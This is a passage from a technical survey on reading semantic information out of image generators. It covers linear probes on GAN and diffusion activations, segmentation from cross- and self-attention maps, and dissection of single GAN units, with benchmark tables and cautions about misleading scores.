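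Some of that advantage may come from spatial context rather than nonlinearity. The nonlinear extractors use 3×3 convolutions, so they also use features from neighbouring positions, which could help with small objects. Testing a nonlinear classifier restricted to one pixel at a time would separate the two effects.

The gaps between the linear and nonlinear extractors may also be underestimates, because all three extractors had the same training settings, which may not have suited the nonlinear ones. On fans in Progressive GAN's bedrooms, the coarse-to-fine extractor scored 1.3 and the linear one 17.9, so the more powerful extractor failed to extract information that a weighted sum could. The evidence for linear encoding is therefore good for large regions such as beds and walls, but weaker for small objects.

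The linear extractor also needs few labelled pictures. With 16, it scored 70.2 on StyleGAN2's faces, which is 88.1% of its score with the full training set. The corresponding percentages were 78.3% for bedrooms and 73.5% for churches. With a single labelled picture, they were 69.8% for faces but only 39.8% for bedrooms.

### One direction per class

Placing the matrices T_i side by side gives each class one long row of weights, which defines a direction in the space of activation vectors. A pixel's score for "bed" is the dot product of its activation vector with the bed row. Since the formula has no constant term, making a vector longer or shorter doesn't change its label, so each class occupies a cone that starts at the origin.

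The bed row isn't necessarily the network's direction for beds, because the labels don't determine that row uniquely. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores at a pixel by the same amount, so the labels stay the same. The labels depend only on differences between rows, such as the bed row minus the wall row. These differences are a better guide to which channels matter for beds, as is a separate classifier trained to tell beds from everything else.

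That separate classifier has a harder task. If three classes lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, the linear scores −x, ½ and x label all three correctly, but no single threshold separates the middle class from the other two. *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2022) applied this stricter test to GAN activations, which also passed.

The classes don't form tight clusters, though. Xu and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of each class and assigned each pixel to the class with the nearest average. On StyleGAN2's faces, this scored 49.6 mIoU, against 82.7 for a trained linear classifier. In the 2021 paper, Xu and Zheng had judged from example pictures that class averages worked reasonably well, but the later scores suggest they are a poor substitute for a trained classifier.

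### Foreground and depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues applied linear probes to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 1,000 pictures from different prompts, using 15 denoising steps for each. After removing unsuitable ones, such as distorted pictures and flat comic art, they had 246 for training and 371 for testing. They used two other networks to label each finished picture: TRACER outlined the most eye-catching object, and MiDaS estimated relative depth.

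A separate probe was trained for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. The foreground probe gives two scores at each position, and the depth probe predicts a single number. In preliminary tests, convolutional layers generally gave weaker results than self-attention layers.

The depth probes, like the foreground probes, did far better on the trained network than on one with random weights. At the last step, their root mean squared error was 0.47 on the decoder's layers, compared with at best 0.95 on the random network.

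A second control used the autoencoder that turns Stable Diffusion's compressed latent into a picture:

| | Foreground, Dice (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Denoising network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

At step 15, a probe on the autoencoder can find most of the foreground, so the final score of 0.85 is weak evidence by itself of what the denoising network adds. The result at step 5 is much stronger evidence, because a linear probe on the denoising network already outlines the object that will appear, while the latent is still so noisy that TRACER can't find an object in the decoded picture.

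The study did not compare its linear probe with a nonlinear one. Concurrent work by Kim and colleagues used small nonlinear networks to read depth from another diffusion model, but the two studies don't show how much a nonlinear probe would improve on a linear one given the same activations.

### Moving an object by editing activations

A probe can find information that a model ignores. *What You Show Is Not What You Get* (2026) gives an example from a model that colours regions of a picture by following a demonstration. In a picture of a person and a dog, the model put none of the demonstrated magenta on the dog. A linear probe trained on other pictures still separated the dog from the scene almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. (AUROC is the chance that a random dog position gets a higher score than a random scene position.)

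Chen and colleagues shifted objects in Stable Diffusion to test whether the model uses what the foreground probe found. They made five shifted masks for each of the 371 test pictures, for 1,855 interventions in total. They edited only the decoder's self-attention layers, and only during the first five denoising steps. TRACER then outlined the object in each finished picture.

The median Dice coefficient was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46. The baseline is well above zero because a large object still overlaps a shifted copy of itself. A similar experiment with shifted depth maps reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

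The prompt and starting noise stayed the same, so the edited activations must have caused the difference. It also helps that the researchers measured the finished picture. Sanghavi, by contrast, removed a depth probe's direction from the activations and measured the same probe's error, which rose by 49% to 165%. Without that direction, the probe outputs the same value for every patch, so its error was bound to rise whether or not the network used the direction.

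The Stable Diffusion result still doesn't isolate the effect of the probe's own direction. Plain gradient descent would move each activation vector along that direction, which is the foreground weights minus the background weights. Chen and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each channel. Channels that barely affect the probe's output can therefore change nearly as much as those that affect it strongly, and some of these weaker channels may have helped to move the object.

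The larger limitation is the number of classes. Separating foreground from background needs only one linear direction, and the same direction can work for dogs, cars and chairs. A network could have that direction without having separate ones for headboards, pillows and curtain rods.

### Linear probes with many classes

Recent work on diffusion transformers has tested many more classes. The scores below are mIoU in percent on ADE20K, which has 150 classes, and VOC2012, which has 20 object classes plus background. All the models were trained on ImageNet, and segmentation labels were used only to train the linear readouts.

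| Diffusion transformer | Activations used | ADE20K | VOC2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, standard encoder | One block | 27.9 | 53.8 |
| Same model | Several blocks | 29.8 | 56.9 |
| Ji and colleagues, no residual connections in encoder | One block | 27.6 | 59.8 |
| Same model | Several blocks | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Xiang and colleagues, base size | Two layers | 30.5 | 64.3 |
| Xiang and colleagues, large size | Four layers | 33.0 | 70.5 |

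Ji and colleagues removed the residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, because they suspected that these connections carry low-level detail into later blocks. When they used activations from one block, removing the connections raised the score by six points on VOC2012 but did not improve it on ADE20K. They reported scores for each model's best block and noise level, which may inflate the results slightly.

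*Conditioning Residuals for Diffusion Models via Representation Feedback* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chose the layers in advance and trained a linear layer on a 16×16 grid of activation vectors. It also tested a small architectural change that feeds a summary of the middle layers to the later ones. This change raised the large model's scores to 33.8 and 71.3.

Their control on the compressed image tested only classification. A linear classifier on the clean latent got 40.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 70.2% for the large model's activations. A segmentation control would also be useful, because the autoencoder's latents were trained to align with a pretrained vision encoder, and that alignment could account for some of the segmentation score.

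In *Geometry Without Coordinates*, Doğan, Leuze and Schöttl (2026) probed the U-Net of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that takes laser-scanner (LiDAR) measurements of street scenes as input. Linear probes scored up to 23.1 mIoU on labelled 3D points, compared with less than 4 for matched Gaussian noise. The noise is an easy control to beat because it contains no information about the scene. The best encoder level was also the one nearest the input, so the raw measurements would have been a harder control. More importantly, the model had learned segmentation from another network's labels, so its activations are poor evidence about diffusion models trained only to generate pictures.

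Flux, a large text-to-image transformer, has much higher scores. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports that a segmentation head on Flux's activations scored 44.8 on ADE20K. The score rose to 54.8 after the researchers normalised and rescaled the channels with the model's own adaptive normalisation layers. A few channels in these transformers have enormous values at every position and carry little local information. They can make a probe do badly even when the other channels contain the information it needs.

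A single linear layer on LingBot-Vision, a self-supervised encoder, scores 53.5 on ADE20K in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026). The lower score of 33.0 for a diffusion transformer could mean that its activations hold less information about the classes, or that some of it needs a nonlinear readout. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues report a nonlinear probe that would distinguish these explanations. The most direct test would be to repeat the 2021 recipe without the hidden layers, keeping everything else unchanged.

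### When a probe's score misleads

*Sparsity-Probe* (2021) points out that linear separation becomes trivial with enough dimensions. A linear classifier with a constant term can fit any two-class labelling of d + 1 points in d dimensions, provided the points don't all lie in one hyperplane. The 2021 recipe uses 8,448 numbers per pixel, so a classifier on them can fit any such labelling of 8,449 pixels, about an eighth of a 256×256 image. A perfect fit to a small training sample therefore doesn't show that a linear readout is enough, and the classifier needs to be scored on new images.

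A wider input can also lower a probe's score. When Doğan and colleagues stacked activations from all levels of their U-Net, the probe did worse than on the best single level. They thought this was because a wider input is harder to fit with the same regularisation. Reporting single layers alongside the stack and trying several widths is safer.

Information can leak from the training set to the test set when their images are too similar. If pixels from one photograph end up in both sets, the probe can learn the colour of a particular bedspread instead of what beds have in common. Dividing neighbouring video frames between the sets causes the same problem. The split should keep all pixels of an image, and all frames of a scene, in the same set.

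Position is a less obvious shortcut. Sanghavi found that probes on a randomly initialised network predicted depth better than a constant guess, probably because the floor at the bottom of an indoor photograph is usually close to the camera. Faces in the standard datasets are centred, so a nose is nearly always in the same place. This may partly explain why Xu and Zheng's extractor got so much further with one labelled picture on faces than on bedrooms. A baseline that predicts the most common class at each position would show how much of the score is due to position.

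A probe tested on another network's labels scores higher if it repeats that network's mistakes. Labelling errors that can't be predicted from the activations reduce both readouts' scores and may make the gap between them look smaller. Chen and colleagues used TRACER both to produce the original masks and to evaluate the results of their interventions.

The choice of classes can affect the scores as much as the labels do. Xu and Zheng dropped every bedroom and church class on which all three extractors scored below 10%, separately for each generator. That left six church classes for Progressive GAN and eleven for StyleGAN2, which helps to explain why Progressive GAN, the older model, has the higher average, 51.3 against 37.7. On trees, which are in both lists, StyleGAN2 scores 76.3 and Progressive GAN 44.6. A fair comparison of two generators needs the same classes for both. Checking the automatic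 labels against a few dozen hand-labelled pictures would show how far to trust them.

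## Getting masks from attention maps

A text-to-image model connects the words of a prompt with places in the picture partly through numbers called attention weights. The weights for "chair", laid out on the image grid, often form a rough outline of the chair. Reading them requires no labelled images or probe, although some newer methods add training to get cleaner masks.

### Attention weights as pictures

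An attention layer lets each image position take in information from elsewhere. In cross-attention the information comes from the prompt, and in self-attention it comes from the image positions themselves. Both kinds of layer compute their weights with the same formula:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) computes cross-attention maps as softmax(QKᵀ/√d). Each row of Q is the query for one image position, a vector of d numbers that a linear map computes from the position's activation vector. Each row of K is the key for one word, also d numbers, which another linear map computes from the word's embedding. The dot product of a query and a key scores how well the position and word match. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words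 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Each row of A therefore describes how one image position divides its attention among the words. Each column holds the attention that every image position gives to one word, so reshaping the column into the image grid produces that word's attention map.

In self-attention the keys also come from image positions, and each row can be reshaped into a map showing where one position gets its information. A 64×64 grid gives 4,096 of these maps, one per position. Each layer also runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries and keys, so a word has a different map for each head, layer and timestep.

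### From word maps to a labelled mask

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these maps into one heat map per word. Their method is called DAAM. Hertz and colleagues had already used such maps earlier in 2022 in Prompt-to-Prompt, a method for editing images. To get a mask with DAAM:

1. Generate an image, and save the chosen word's column from every cross-attention head at every denoising step.
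2. Fold each column into a grid and enlarge all the grids to the same size.
3. Average them over heads, layers and timesteps.
4. Keep the positions above a threshold, such as 40% of the map's highest value.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers with eight heads each, so 50 denoising steps give 6,400 maps for a single word. Tang and colleagues averaged these maps. For nouns, they tested the averages by using them to segment the named objects, and for other parts of speech, they had people rate the maps.

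Two word maps can be combined into one labelled mask. Suppose the prompt is "cat sofa" and the image has only six positions. At each position, the weights for "cat" and "sofa" add up to less than 1 because the prompt's start and end markers get the rest.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is there | cat | cat | sofa | sofa | sofa | wall |
| "cat" map | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
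| "sofa" map | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Label | cat | cat | sofa | sofa | sofa | background |

The 40% threshold is 0.12 for "cat", which keeps positions 1 and 2, and 0.16 for "sofa", which keeps positions 2 to 5. Position 2 passes both thresholds and is labeled "cat", the word with the higher value there. Position 6 passes neither, so it becomes background.

Maps that are good individually can still give a bad mask when compared with each other. Doubling every value in the "sofa" map, for example, doesn't change the order of its positions or which ones are above its threshold. But position 2 now has 0.40 for "sofa" and 0.24 for "cat", so its label changes from "cat" to "sofa", and the cat's IoU drops from 1 to 0.5.

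DAAM has this problem on real photographs. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested it on PASCAL VOC, where its mean average precision, a measure of whether a map ranks the right positions highest, was 75.7%. When each position took the label with the highest value, the mIoU was only 5.9%.

Dividing each map by its own maximum would fix the toy example, since position 2 would then have 0.8 for "cat" and 0.5 for "sofa", but it doesn't always help. In tests on a newer model, *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 lowered the mIoU on COCO-Object from 61.8 to 57.0.

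### Regions without words

Self-attention can divide an image into regions without a prompt, because two positions on the same object tend to get their information from the same places. *Diffuse, Attend, and Segment* (2023) introduced DiffSeg, which does this using Stable Diffusion without further training. It enlarges the coarser self-attention maps, then averages all the maps over heads and layers. It then repeatedly merges similar maps and assigns each position to the merged map with the highest value there.

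DiffSeg measures similarity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is 0 for identical maps. On a four-position image, the maps (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) have a divergence of about 0.05, so DiffSeg would probably merge them. Replacing the second map with (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) raises the divergence to 0.83, which suggests that the two maps belong to different objects.

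DiffCut, which Couairon and colleagues published in 2024, works from activations instead of attention weights. It takes the activation vectors from the last layer of the U-Net's encoder and builds a graph with one node per position, linking positions more strongly if their vectors are similar. It then looks for the division into two groups, A and B, with the lowest normalised cut:

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/assoc(A) + cut(A, B)/assoc(B)

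Here cut(A, B) is the total strength of the links between the groups, and assoc(A) is the total strength of all links from A to the whole graph. Without the division by assoc, the smallest cut would often remove a single weakly linked position. DiffCut then splits each group again in the same way.

Nakhli, Ramachandran and Ballan (2026), in *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies*, argue that self-attention maps have sharp edges but respond more to fine structure than to meaning, while the encoder's activations are more meaningful but have a resolution of only 16×16. They enlarge the activations and multiply the self-attention matrix by them, so that each position gets a weighted average of the activations it attends to. They then compare these averages by cosine similarity, which gives each position a similarity map over the whole image.

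They also choose the timestep separately for each position. For a point on a truck's tyre, the similarity map covers the wheels at low timesteps, then expands to the truck and finally to most of the foreground as the timestep increases. In tests of six diffusion models on images with both part and object outlines, attention maps overlapped parts better at low timesteps and whole objects better at high ones. This fits the earlier finding that large classes become readable before small ones as the noise decreases.

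The method computes similarity maps at 22 timesteps and finds where each position's map changes abruptly. Most positions have three to five stable stretches between these changes, and the method uses the second. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it scored 27.8 mIoU, against 25.6 with one fixed timestep for every position. Using attention maps alone, instead of similarity maps that combine attention with activations, cut the score to 17.7, so combining the two helped much more than choosing a timestep for each position. The full method takes 15 seconds per image, about three times as long as DiffSeg.

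The table gives mIoU in percent for methods that use no words. The first three rows come from *Seg4Diff* and the others from Nakhli and colleagues. SSD-1B is a smaller model distilled from SDXL.

| Method and model | VOC | Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes | COCO-Object | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSeg, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 49.8 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 44.2 |
| DiffCut, SSD-1B | 62.0 | 54.1 | 42.4 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 46.1 |
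| *Seg4Diff*, Stable Diffusion 3 | 54.9 | 52.6 | 44.9 | 24.2 | 38.5 | 49.7 |
| DiffCut, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 21.1 | 13.4 | 31.2 | 19.7 |
| Nakhli and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 58.2 | 55.4 | 45.3 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 45.0 |
| Nakhli and colleagues, SSD-1B | 58.6 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 48.3 |
| Nakhli and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61.7 | 58.6 | 46.7 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 49.7 |

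Adaptive timesteps beat DiffCut easily on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the comparison that Nakhli and colleagues emphasise. On SSD-1B, however, DiffCut's listed scores are higher on five of the six datasets, so the ranking depends heavily on the model and settings. The SSD-1B scores don't establish that DiffCut is the better method, because Nakhli and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the two sets of scores may differ in image resolution.

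These scores also don't measure whether a method can name the regions, because the evaluation uses the correct segmentation to match masks with classes before computing mIoU. When Nakhli and colleagues named their masks with CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text, the score fell from 58.2 to 44.0 on VOC and from 55.4 to 22.4 on Context, where naming the regions was harder than finding them.

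### Joint attention in diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux put the words and the image positions into one sequence, and each attention head computes a single matrix over that sequence. With 4,096 image positions and 77 text tokens (words, pieces of words and markers), the matrix has 4,173 rows and columns. It has four blocks: image to image, image to text, text to image, and text to text. A word's map is its column in the image-to-text block, which has one row per image position. The text-to-image block also links words with positions, but its maps tend to cover only part of an object.

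*Seg4Diff* turns the image-to-text block into masks as follows:

1. Add noise to a photograph, at step 8 of a 28-step schedule.
2. Write a prompt that consists of the names of the classes in the photograph, such as "car mountain sky water".
3. Run the network once and take the image-to-text weights from one layer, averaged over its heads.
4. Average the maps of any class name that has several tokens, and give each position the class with the highest weight.

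Mask quality depends heavily on the layer used. In Stable Diffusion 3, the ninth layer gives the best masks, and the middle layers generally do better than early or late ones. The ninth layer also stands out in two measurements that don't use masks. The vectors it passes on from the text are much larger than those from the image, and its image activations group by content, while those of most layers group mainly by position.

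The researchers then blurred the image-to-text weights across neighbouring words in one layer at a time while the model generated images. This mixes up which words each position attends to without changing its total attention to text. Blurring the ninth layer produced images that no longer matched the prompt, while blurring other layers did little damage. This is good evidence that the model uses the ninth layer's alignment between words and places. The ninth layer was also the best in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the twelfth and seventeenth stood out in Flux, so users of another model have to search for the best layer again.

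With Stable Diffusion 3, the method scored 89.2 mIoU on VOC, 62.0 on COCO-Object, 49.0 on Context, 34.2 on ADE20K and 26.5 on Cityscapes. These scores leave out the background class, and the prompt contained the right class names. A user with an unfamiliar photograph would have to supply the names or get them from another model.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran the same method with a background class on two of the datasets and got 46.7 on VOC and 31.1 on COCO-Object, roughly half the original scores. The two papers' results agree to within a point on the three datasets scored without background in both. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the background, which no single word describes well.

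MAVISEG is their attempt to get better masks from the same weights. It averages the maps over several timesteps, compares each position with typical examples of each class from unlabelled images, and spreads scores between similar positions. The spreading step repeats one formula:

F_new = α · P · F + (1 − α) · S

S holds the original scores, and F holds the current ones, which start equal to S. P links each position mainly to the about 60 positions with the most similar activations, and α is 0.9. A position in the middle of a bus can thus take its label from other parts of the bus, even if its own scores are ambiguous.

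They applied this to *Seg4Diff* and ConceptAttention (Helbling et al., 2025). ConceptAttention scores each position by the dot product of the attention layer's output there and a vector for the word, so it's closer to an untrained linear readout than to a map of attention weights. The table gives mIoU in percent, with background counted on VOC and COCO-Object.

| Method | VOC | Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes | COCO-Object | COCO-Stuff |
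|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | 5.9 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| ConceptAttention | 52.7 | 44.6 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| ConceptAttention with MAVISEG | 57.4 | 50.6 | 24.6 | 23.1 | 33.2 | 35.7 |
| *Seg4Diff* | 46.7 | 48.4 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| *Seg4Diff* with MAVISEG | 53.2 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 35.6 | 33.8 |

Spreading scores between positions accounts for most of the gain. Spreading alone raises ConceptAttention's VOC score from 52.7 to 56.4, whereas the class examples alone lower the score to 51.8. The gain is large for objects with a solid interior, such as trains (11.1 points) and buses (9.4), and close to zero for bicycles and sofas.

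### When attention piles up on "a" and "with"

Each position's attention weights must add up to 1, so a patch of empty wall has to attend to some words even if none describes it. *RefAM* (Kukleva, Simsar and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this leftover attention goes to stop words such as "a" and "with". In later layers, one to three tokens per sentence typically become global attention sinks, which receive at least ten times the average attention and have almost uniform maps. The average entropy of these maps is 8.31, compared with 8.32 for a perfectly even map over 4,096 positions.

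A sink on "a" does no harm if the user discards that word's map. But about 10% of the sinks fell on colour words and another 10% on other meaningful words. If "red" becomes a sink in "the red car", its map no longer helps distinguish the red car from a blue one.

RefAM absorbs the surplus attention by appending extra stop words and a few colours to the description. It computes the attention, then discards the maps of the added words and the original stop words. It averages the remaining maps, takes the brightest position, and passes that point to SAM, a segmentation model trained on labelled masks, which draws the outline.

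On the video benchmark Ref-DAVIS17, the added words raised the share of points that landed on the right object from 59.8% to 68.9%. Replacing them with random vectors still gave 65.5%, so most of the benefit comes from having extra vectors to absorb the surplus attention, whatever their meaning.

RefCOCO tests whether a method can find the one object that a phrase describes. On its validation images, RefAM with Flux scored 52.2 mIoU, against 49.5 for HybridGL, the best earlier method without extra training. On the related RefCOCOg dataset, HybridGL scored higher, 51.3 to 48.1. RefAM also uses a separate step based on spatial relations in the phrase. Removing that step lowers a related overlap score on one RefCOCO test set from 46.2 to 35.8, while removing the added words lowers it only to 41.3. Because the final score depends so much on the spatial step, it is a poor measure of what attention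 alone can locate.

### Training a segmenter on attention masks

*Diffuse2Seg* uses self-attention to produce training masks for a separate segmentation network. It looks for objects and parts of any size, without naming them:

1. Resize a photograph to 1120×1120 and run Stable Diffusion 2 on it once, with an empty prompt, no added noise and the timestep set to 150.
2. Average the self-attention weights over heads and combine two high-resolution decoder layers. The result is a matrix A that links 19,600 positions to each other.
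3. Place a starting point at every sixth position in each direction, and spread each point into a soft map of the object around it.
4. Merge similar maps at six levels of strictness, so that a wheel and a whole car can both become masks.
5. Separate disconnected regions, and remove tiny masks and near-duplicates.

The third step finds the map f that minimises

(1/p) Σ_i (Σ_j A_ij (f_j − f_i)²)^(p/2) + (λ/2) ‖f − f⁰‖²

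where f⁰ is 1 at the starting point and 0 elsewhere. The first term is large when two positions with a strong attention link have different values, so minimising it spreads the point across the object. The second term ties the map weakly to its starting point. Setting p to 2 would penalise sharp jumps heavily and blur the edges, so the method uses 1.6.

On SA-1B, SAM's large collection of labelled images, these masks had an average recall of 20.7%, compared with 16.0% for an adapted DiffSeg and 16.4% for UnSAM, which builds on DINO features. Average recall is the share of labelled objects that a method finds, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Wrong masks don't lower the score, and each method may propose up to 1,000 masks per image. The recall of these masks was 38.9% for large objects and 2.6% for small ones.

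The researchers then trained a smaller network on the masks and fine-tuned its decoder on a few labelled images. With 100 labelled images, it reached 93.5% of the average recall of a comparable network trained on 100,000 labelled images. With 5,000 it matched that network, and with 10,000 its average recall was 1.4 points higher.

The unsupervised network had reached most of the 93.5% before fine-tuning. Its recall averaged 40.6% over six benchmarks, which is 79% of the supervised network's 51.1%. It had trained on 400,000 images without human labels. Besides the diffusion masks, its training appears to have included masks from CutLER, a detector built on DINO features, and its encoder started from DINO weights. The result therefore doesn't isolate what diffusion attention contributes, though it is useful to someone with a small labelling budget. SA-1B has about 100 masks per image, so 100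 labelled images contain roughly 10,000 outlines.

### Recognising a bad map

If several words have nearly the same flat map, attention sinks are the likely cause. A quick test is to look at the map of "a" or the end marker. Image positions can also be sinks, as earlier studies of other vision models found, and would appear as the same few bright spots in every map.

If the map for "cat" also covers the dog, related words are probably interfering with each other. Tang and colleagues found that cohyponyms, words for different things of the same kind, made the generated images worse. They also found that the maps for adjectives cover too much of the image, so the map for "red" in "a red car" may include much of the street. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a similar problem in diffusion transformers, where a method can locate a horse correctly but label it a cow. Comparing each position with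 typical images of the classes is meant to reduce this mislabeling.

Blocky edges and missing small objects usually come from the attention map's low resolution. A 64×64 map of a Cityscapes photograph has one value for each 32×16-pixel block, so a thin pole may be narrower than a block. Enlarging the map smooths its edges but can't recover the pole. Hollow objects, which have a clear outline but an uncertain middle, are a separate problem, and spreading scores between similar positions can fix them.

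Methods that don't use text often produce regions that follow colour or texture instead of objects. Nakhli and colleagues show such failures in shadows and cluttered scenes, and *Diffuse2Seg* sometimes splits the sky into several pieces. A higher timestep may help, since attention then covers larger regions, but it will also lose object parts.

### Heads are not units

A clean map for "chair" means the queries at the chair's positions match the key for "chair" better than the queries elsewhere do. Each match is a sum over all d channels of a head, so the map can't show whether any one channel responds to chairs.

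Applying the same rotation R to the queries and keys leaves every attention map unchanged, because (QR)(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ. But the rotation can turn channels that each carried one concept into mixtures of many. Two models could therefore have identical attention maps even if only one of them has any channels that carry a single concept.

An attention head isn't a unit in the sense used in dissection, because it has a different map for each word in the prompt, while a unit has one activation map for a given image and timestep. A head's map is therefore defined only for a chosen word. The softmax also gives a word a map even if the object it names is absent from the image, whereas a unit can stay inactive.

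Researchers have nonetheless matched heads to concepts. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes head relevance vectors, which record how strongly each cross-attention head responds to visual concepts. While the model generates random images, the procedure samples one word for each concept, computes the words' keys in every head, and measures how well they match the image's queries. Users can then choose the heads relevant to a concept, whereas DAAM averages over all heads.

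This matching uses words rather than segmentation masks. *Seg4Diff* does score individual heads against masks, and its pictures show heads in the ninth layer attending to different parts of a bear, such as the ears and legs. But those maps are all for the word "bear", and a few pictures can't establish that the same head would pick out a cat's or a mouse's ears. Testing that would require part masks for many kinds of animal, with each head scored on every part.

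## Labelling single units in a GAN generator

A channel, or unit, in a GAN generator has one activation map for each picture, so researchers can compare it with segmentation masks without choosing a prompt word first. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues did this for Progressive GANs that generate rooms and churches, and used the comparison to label single units with names such as "table" or "tree". They then switched groups of units off and on to see whether the objects disappeared or appeared.

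### The dissection procedure

To label every unit in a layer:

1. Generate pictures from random vectors and save the layer's activation maps. Bau and colleagues scored units on 1,000 pictures.
2. Run a trained segmentation network on the finished pictures. Theirs had learned from the hand-labelled ADE20K scenes and recognises 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, to catch units that specialise in one part.
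3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the picture.
4. For each pairing of a unit and a class, choose an activation threshold, using a separate set of pictures.
5. Compute the IoU between the thresholded map and the class mask, averaging the overlap and the union over all pictures before dividing.
6. Give the unit the name of the class with the highest IoU.

In symbols, the score of unit u for class c is

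IoU(u, c) = E|M_t ∧ s_c(x)| / E|M_t ∨ s_c(x)|

where M_t is the set of pixels at which the unit's enlarged map exceeds the threshold t, and s_c(x) is the mask of class c in picture x. The symbol ∧ keeps the pixels that are in both masks, ∨ keeps those in at least one, and E averages over random pictures. The threshold is the one that maximises the information quality ratio:

t = argmax I(M_t; s_c) / H(M_t, s_c)

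The mutual information I measures how much knowing whether the unit is on at a pixel reduces the uncertainty about whether the class is there. The joint entropy H is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio I/H is 0 if the two masks are independent and 1 if each determines the other. A unit that is on everywhere except on chairs would also reach 1 for chairs, but its IoU with them would be 0.

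Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching its class if the IoU was above 0.05 and the pixel accuracy above 0.75. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two masks agree, whether both are on or both off.

### Object units in the middle layers

In a dining-room generator, unit 65 of the third layer matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. These tables differ in colour, material, shape and clutter, so the unit isn't simply matching one pattern of pixels. In a living-room generator, unit 37 of the fourth layer matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In total, 31 of the 512 units in the dining-room layer match tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 in the living-room layer match sofas.

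What a unit matches depends heavily on its layer. The living-room generator has 14 internal convolutional layers. In the first, only two units come close to matching an object class, both with a bias towards the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 have many units that match objects and their parts. From layer 10 on, units mostly match materials, edges and colours.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a similar peak in a generator of kitchen images. Units in its fifth layer matched 41 object parts but only 19 whole objects. In an image classifier, whole objects were more common than parts and peaked in the last convolutional layer. Comparing two networks at a single depth could therefore measure one at its peak and the other far from its own.

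The label "tree" also means something different for a unit in a generator than for one in a classifier, which responds to a tree in the photograph. The generator unit is active before the picture exists, so it can't be detecting anything in it, but it may help to produce the tree.

### How chance can pass both cut-offs

Suppose a class covers 10% of all pixels and a unit is active at 12% of all pixels. The table compares a unit that matches the class with one whose activity is unrelated to it. For the unrelated unit, the expected overlap is 0.10 × 0.12, or 1.2% of all pixels.

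| | Real match | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Union | 10 + 12 − 5.6 = 16.4% | 10 + 12 − 1.2 = 20.8% |
| IoU | 0.34 | 0.058 |
| Pixel accuracy | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Information quality ratio | 0.11 | 0 |

The unrelated unit passes both cut-offs. Its pixel accuracy is high because the class is absent and the unit is inactive at most pixels, and each of those pixels counts as agreement.

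If the class covers a share p of the pixels and the unit a share q, the IoU expected by chance is pq/(p + q − pq). When p and q are equal, a unit can be expected to pass both cut-offs by chance if that share is between about 9.5% and 14.6%. For smaller classes the chance IoU is too low, and for larger ones the chance pixel accuracy is too low. An IoU of 0.06 could therefore be good evidence that a unit matches a small class such as "lamp", but no evidence that it matches a large one such as "bed".

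One control is to pair each unit's maps with the masks of other pictures and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of threshold and best class. Doing this many times gives a range of IoUs that the unit can reach without responding to the picture's content. A label is worth keeping only if its real IoU is above nearly all of them. The shuffled search has to include every class, because the best of several hundred chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Shuffling also identifies units that merely follow position, since a unit that is always on at the top of the picture will match ceilings about as well after the shuffle as before.

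Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, raise the same worry about small positive IoUs and propose using the AUC instead, with a significance test. The AUC is the chance that a random picture with the concept activates the unit more than a random picture without it. The test helps to rule out luck, but with thousands of pictures even a weak association can be significant, so the size of the AUC still matters.

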